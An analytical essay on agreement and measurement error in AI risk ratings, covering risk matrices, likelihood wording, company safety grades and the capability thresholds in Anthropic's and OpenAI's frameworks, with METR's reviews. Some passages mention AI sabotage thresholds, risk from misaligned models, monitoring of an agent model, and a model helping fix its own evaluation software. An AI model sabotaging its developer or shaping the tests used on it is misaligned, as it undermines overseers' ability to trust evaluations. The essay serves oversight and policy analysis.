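A matrix also makes agreement easier, because several combinations of likelihood and severity lead to the same rating. One assessor might estimate a 60% chance of five deaths and another a 5% chance of 100 million deaths. Both would report a "medium" risk, although the first expects 3 deaths on average and the second 5 million. Two people who picked boxes at random would choose the same box 11% of the time but reach the same overall rating 33% of the time.

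The best-known critique of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* According to Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, Cox found that they can give identical ratings to very different risks, rate smaller risks above larger ones, and correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (less than 10% for some typical matrices).

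A matrix with two levels on each axis shows why risk matrices can reliably rank only a small fraction of pairs of risks. Suppose chances range from 0 to 100%, losses range from 0 to $100 million, and the cut-offs are at 50% and $50 million. A risk above both cut-offs always has a larger expected loss than a risk below both. No other comparison is guaranteed to be right. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, two randomly chosen risks fall into these opposite corners only 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 12.5% of the time. The ratings may put many other pairs in the right order, but an assessor can't tell which ones from the ratings alone.

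Cox's most striking result is that a matrix can be worse than random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events are less likely. Using the same two-level matrix, consider six such risks:

| Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5 million | $3.5 million | Medium |
| 60% | $15 million | $9 million | Medium |
| 45% | $30 million | $13.5 million | Low |
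| 30% | $45 million | $13.5 million | Low |
| 15% | $60 million | $9 million | Medium |
| 5% | $70 million | $3.5 million | Medium |

In the matrix, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. Someone who used it to decide which risks to reduce first would get every comparison between a "medium" and a "low" risk wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right.

How often a matrix makes ranking errors depends on the risks. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that Cox's basic argument about these errors assumes that likelihood and severity are independent and evenly distributed, and that a negative correlation makes errors more common. AI risks may well have such a correlation, because chatbots make minor errors constantly and major disasters are rare. But six risks chosen to lie along one line are an extreme case. A real list would probably contain some risks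 that are both more likely and more severe than others, and a matrix would often rank those correctly.

### What defenders of risk matrices say

Talbot accepts that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead, especially when people are inexperienced or have an agenda. But Talbot defends them because they produce timely results in a well-run workshop and present complex information clearly. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examine the problem of negative correlation but agree that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low.

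This is a good argument for using a matrix during a meeting. If one assessor puts a risk in the top row and another puts it in the bottom row, they know where to start talking. It is a weaker argument for using the final ratings to decide how to spend money, because that decision depends on differences within the boxes as well as between them.

In a direct reply to Cox, Talbot also calls the article's only table of severity levels a poor example and notes that it lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would make assessors more consistent, but they wouldn't fix the examples above, which already have exact numerical cut-offs and go wrong because their levels are too wide.

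Narrower levels can partly fix this problem. Suppose each level covers a tenfold range on both axes, and the overall rating is the sum of the two level numbers. Expected harm can then vary 100-fold within one rating, and each step up multiplies both ends of that range by ten. A risk rated two steps higher therefore always has at least as much expected harm, though risks one step apart can still be in the wrong order. However, the scale would need ten severity levels to cover everything from one death to human extinction.

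*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For AI risks, the numbers would often be little more than guesses, but a team can still write down ranges for the probability and the harm before looking up a rating, then use the matrix to display those estimates.

Assessors may also avoid the ends of each axis, a habit that raises exact agreement. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known flaws of risk matrices in an article on a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice.

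### What readers understand by "very likely"

Many matrices and expert reports describe likelihood in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand these words as the IPCC intends.

In one study, 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. According to DeSmog, a website that covers climate misinformation, three-quarters of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 90%. Nearly half took it to mean less than 66%, which is below even the IPCC's threshold for "likely".

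The experiment also compared ways of explaining the words. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes one group that received no guidance and another that could consult the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one. DeSmog reports that access to the definitions improved understanding only slightly.

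Budescu's team later repeated the test with 25 samples in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants gave a best estimate and a lower and upper bound for each of eight sentences (Budescu, 2016). The bounds show whether two readers with different best estimates would still accept each other's.

Printing numbers next to the words doesn't completely solve the problem. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that in one of Budescu's studies, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions even when they saw the figures. Budescu suggested that readers' beliefs about the events influenced their answers, although the researchers had told them not to give their opinions. The team still recommended including the numbers.

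The same could happen with AI risks, on which many people hold strong views. Even readers who follow the IPCC's definitions could take "very unlikely" to mean 9% or 0.1%, because it covers everything below 10%. The Delphi study avoided these problems for likelihood by asking for percentages, but it kept the wide levels for severity.

### Letter grades for AI companies

Some expert panels rate companies instead of risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine AI companies from A+ to F. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, converted the grades into numbers and averaged them.

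The overall scores show how much a cut-off can matter:

| Company | Score | Grade | Score needed for the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.7 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+ and Google DeepMind was 0.01 points above the minimum for a C. If all seven experts graded OpenAI in all six areas, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have given it a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but its score may have dropped by as little as 0.02 points.

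The index does not show how far the experts agreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The experts also decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and not all of them graded every area, so a difference in grades between two areas could partly reflect who graded them. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

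Keeping individual grades confidential may help the experts grade frankly, since their names are public. The institute could still publish the number of graders and the standard deviation of their grades for each company and area. Readers could then tell whether the gap between a C and a C+ is larger than the usual disagreement between two experts.

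## Thresholds that trigger safeguards or legal duties

A threshold is a cut-off that triggers an action when a model crosses it, such as stronger security or a legal duty to manage risks. Suppose that two assessors each estimate a model's capability and report only whether it is above or below a threshold. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the model is really $d$ units below the threshold, each assessor places it below with probability $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They agree with probability

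$$\Phi(d)^2 + (1 - \Phi(d))^2$$

| Distance below the threshold | Each assessor says "below" | The two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The assessors are equally skilled in every row. If they had assessed 20 models, 18 of them three units below the threshold and two exactly at it, they would agree about 95% of the time overall, but only about half the time on the two at the threshold. A record of agreement about clearly safe models is therefore little help in predicting whether assessors will agree on the next difficult case. Few models come close to any one threshold, so the best available evidence is how companies have handled the individual models that did.

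### Similar names for different levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research and development. The current version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on December 2.

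The policy doesn't name the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

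OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies High and Critical levels to three main dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

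Both companies have levels for AI that speeds up AI research, but the levels describe different events:

| Level | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (used until February 2026) | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, automated R&D (since July 2026) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
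| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months |

If automation tripled the speed of progress, a company could meet Anthropic's current threshold but fall short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level might come much earlier than either, because giving every researcher a better assistant might not double the speed of progress. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. In its September 2025 version, one level applied when AI had "substantially" accelerated progress compared with historical rates, so two assessors could agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast and still disagree about whether the level applied.

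Anthropic's definition is more precise, but it took several attempts. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic later acknowledged could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, the company chose the rate of progress. If models normally improve in a year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate means a year's improvement is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

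In July, Anthropic also clarified that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only keep progress at its old speed, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Sixteen employees and one answer below 50%

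In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels, so the benchmarks could no longer settle the question. The company relied instead on its researchers' impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, either then or with improvements expected soon.

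METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.

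The apparent unanimity emerged only after Anthropic sought clarification from five of the 16 employees, who had initially given a different answer. The company said they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the most accurate summary is that 15 employees eventually put the chance below 50%.

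At first, 11 of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer, so between 46% and 54% of all pairs of employees gave the same answer, depending on how the other five were divided. After the follow-up, all 15 who answered gave the same answer. The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could not have revealed whether any of the 11 had chosen too low an answer because they misunderstood the question.

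Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule the higher safety level in or out, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage low estimates. It recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and either an option for chances below 1% or a question that lets respondents enter any percentage.

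Finer questions did reveal wide differences. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the system card for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, on how much the model raised productivity. Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People can disagree that much about a model's usefulness and still agree that it cannot replace a researcher, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close each of them thinks it is to doing so.

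A mistaken "no" in the survey would have mattered less than it might seem, because neither of the two safeguards that AI R&D-4 required depended on the answer. One was a report on sabotage risks, which Anthropic had promised to write for every new model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The other was a set of security measures called ASL-3, which Opus 4.6 already had.

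### What it takes to rule out a level

In August 2026, tests of OpenAI's upcoming model Astra showed large improvements in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

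"Does not cross" and "cannot rule out" may describe the same estimate. Suppose an assessor's best estimate puts a model one unit below a threshold, with a standard error of 1 and no other evidence. The model then has a 16% chance of being above the threshold. The assessor would report "does not cross" if asked which side is more likely, but "cannot rule out" if required to be 95% sure before ruling the level out. Under the 95% requirement, any estimate less than 1.6 units below the threshold would also be reported as "cannot rule out".

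A framework should state how much certainty it requires. Otherwise, two assessors with the same estimate can choose different labels because they apply different standards of proof. In the Anthropic survey, employees with different estimates could choose the same answer, and the lowest answer could not support a 95% standard even if every employee chose it.

Astra also shows that a company can commit to a level in advance and still leave much of its response undecided. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds. The framework committed OpenAI to act during development, but not to the particular measures OpenAI announced for Astra.

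### Is 1.97 less than two?

Anthropic's doubling rule provided the clearest case of a threshold splitting people with similar estimates. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

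METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" also describes a factor of 1.3, which is much further from the threshold. Suppose again that a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power. Progress at 1.3 times the normal rate then equals a 17-fold increase, and progress at 1.97 times that rate equals a 76-fold increase, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

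METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public findings that the threshold appears to have been crossed already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

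METR's wider investigation estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 1.97 and the chance of a factor above two is just under 50%. This is only a rough guide to the threshold, which uses a different baseline in Anthropic's policy and also depends on why progress sped up. But it shows why informed people could reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing much about the speed.

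On November 9, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told US securities regulators that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that these statements are compatible because the first was about one model, while the second relied on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows a determination on that broader basis because a company that waits for a doubling to appear in its benchmarks may recognise it too late.

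Allowing expectations to count toward the threshold makes it more useful as a warning but harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed to avoid helping competitors. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it might not have produced agreement.

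Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop development. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. If the public version of a risk report covering a model above the threshold leaves out important information, outside experts must review the report. Anthropic has committed to delaying development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. On November 10, the company was still working out what its determination implied.

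### Legal tiers and computing power

Company levels have influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, most of the AI Act's risk tiers depend on a system's use rather than its capability. The Act bans a few uses, imposes extensive duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. The provider first assesses whether a system in a listed high-risk area is exempt from the high-risk tier, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

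In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in businesses under a draft of the EU AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study measured how often the rules were unclear, not how often separate assessors agreed. The final text of the Act also differs from the draft.

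An overall agreement figure could hide such uncertainty. If two lawyers agreed on all the clear cases and guessed independently on the unclear ones, choosing "high-risk" half the time, they would agree on 80% of systems, with a kappa of 0.58. On the unclear systems, for which a company would most need legal advice, they would agree only half the time.

Thresholds based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, produce much more consistent results. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Two auditors with the same records and counting rules should get nearly the same number without having to judge the model's capabilities, and a company can predict before training whether its model will exceed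 a threshold.

A count of operations can be reliable without being a valid measure of risk. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If those counts include everything SB 53 counts, such as later fine-tuning, these models would fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Two auditors could agree perfectly on that classification even though it would put some of the world's most capable models in the lower category.

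A fixed compute threshold also becomes less suitable as training methods improve. If developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below both legal thresholds, and be no less dangerous. Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must carry out a risk assessment than for deciding what safeguards their models need. Even for that purpose, regulators need a way to include capable models that used less compute, which the AI Act gives the European Commission.

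### The case for a few coarse levels

Coarse levels have a practical advantage over detailed estimates because people can agree in advance on what to do when a model reaches them. Once a model is ready for release, every week of delay costs its developer money, which gives the developer a reason to find the risk acceptable. A rule set before the model exists, such as "no deployment at High without safeguards", leaves less room for that kind of reasoning.

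People can also support the same rule for different reasons. One official may worry about terrorists stealing a model and another about the model sabotaging its developer, yet both can support strong security at a given level without agreeing on the probability of either event. Similarly, in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and based its conclusion partly on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

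A public threshold can also help competitors make promises that depend on each other. Under Anthropic's policy, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a model above or near the automated R&D threshold can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their safety measures or delay its own work until it can. Such a promise needs a threshold that all the companies can recognise. Separate estimates of expected harm from each company would be more informative, but it would be much harder to build an agreement on them.

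There is recent reason to doubt that companies will keep commitments they make in advance. The first versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version dropped this as a general commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. That argument is serious, but Anthropic dropped the commitment as its models approached a level where it might have applied.

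Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even then, because a commitment that applies only when the company still agrees with it adds little. The opposing view is that a badly drawn line can waste effort or direct it at the wrong danger. Anthropic's move from fixed lists of safeguards to written arguments reflects this concern, since it found the lists too rigid for future models. A reasonable compromise is to let companies change a threshold only for models whose testing has not begun.

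Committing to a rule also doesn't make the measurement more accurate. If crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, the pressure shifts from the decision about safeguards to the decision about whether the model crossed it. In the opening example, an assessor whose estimates run one unit too low would have an 84% chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold, instead of 50%. A firm rule therefore needs better measurement and more independent assessors than a flexible one.

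### Safety margins

A company can act before its estimate reaches the threshold. In this table, one assessor with a standard error of 1 triggers safeguards either at the threshold or two units below it:

| True position of the model | Safeguards triggered without a margin | Safeguards triggered with a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 below | 2% | 50% |
| 1 below | 16% | 84% |
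| At the threshold | 50% | 98% |
| 1 above | 84% | 99.9% |

The margin moves the point of greatest disagreement between assessors to two units below the threshold, where missing a model does less harm, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. It also gives many models safeguards they don't need. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback with Claude Fable 5.1. The company reported in its *System Card* (2026) that it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests.

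Choosing the size of a margin is difficult without knowing how large the errors are. Anthropic's early policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model, but the company later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, which leaves each assessor to decide how far that is.

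Under the doubling rule, the margin might have to be large. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval, and future estimates are equally uncertain, a company would have to act at an estimate of about 1.3 to have a 97.5% chance of acting by the time progress had truly doubled. Many people would consider that too early for the most expensive measures. The company could start with cheaper ones, such as more frequent measurement and outside review, and add the rest as the estimate rises. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly set alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reached a critical level.

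### Reporting the distance

The simplest improvement is to publish the estimate and its uncertainty next to the label. Readers in August who saw "about 1.97, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3" would have known that the estimate was close to the threshold and that the label could easily be wrong. They could also compare the next estimate with this one, even if both were on the same side of the threshold.

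A risk label can stay the same while confidence in it falls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic kept the risk from automated R&D at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, partly because the model had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and someone who followed only the labels would have seen only this second change.

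Some thresholds have no natural unit. For example, no single number measures how close a model is to replacing a rare weapons specialist. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of this level "with some uncertainty", which could mean a 5% chance of being wrong or a 40% chance. Each assessor could instead give a probability that the model has crossed the threshold and name the abilities it still lacks. If publishing the details would help attackers or competitors, a company could still publish the probability.

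### Second determinations and safety cases

A second assessor helps most if either assessor can trigger the safeguards. If their errors are independent, a single assessor misses a model one unit above the threshold 16% of the time, and both miss it only 2.5% of the time. This rule also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 16% to 29% for a model one unit below the threshold.

Most of the benefit of a second assessor disappears if both assessors make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both miss the model above the threshold about 10% of the time. They would also agree more often, so a high agreement figure could mean that the second assessor adds little. Two teams that use the same benchmarks, or read the same summary of a staff survey, are likely to share errors. A second team should run some of its own tests and reach a conclusion before it sees the first team's.

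METR's reviews of Anthropic were more independent than an internal check would be, but not fully independent. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for the review of the February report and could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and removed nothing. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted its summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it. Like Anthropic, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

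A written safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, lets a reviewer disagree with part of the reasoning. In its February review, METR separately rated the quality of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with each major claim. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D but found significant problems in the analysis, including with the survey's lowest answer. It was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low, since AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. If METR had been asked only whether it accepted the conclusion, its answer would have been "yes", without these reservations.

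Safety cases still depend on someone checking their evidence, which is becoming harder as companies use AI to produce it. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company considered the risk small for that model. For a model close to a threshold, a second assessor could repeat the most important tests with software that the model did not help write.
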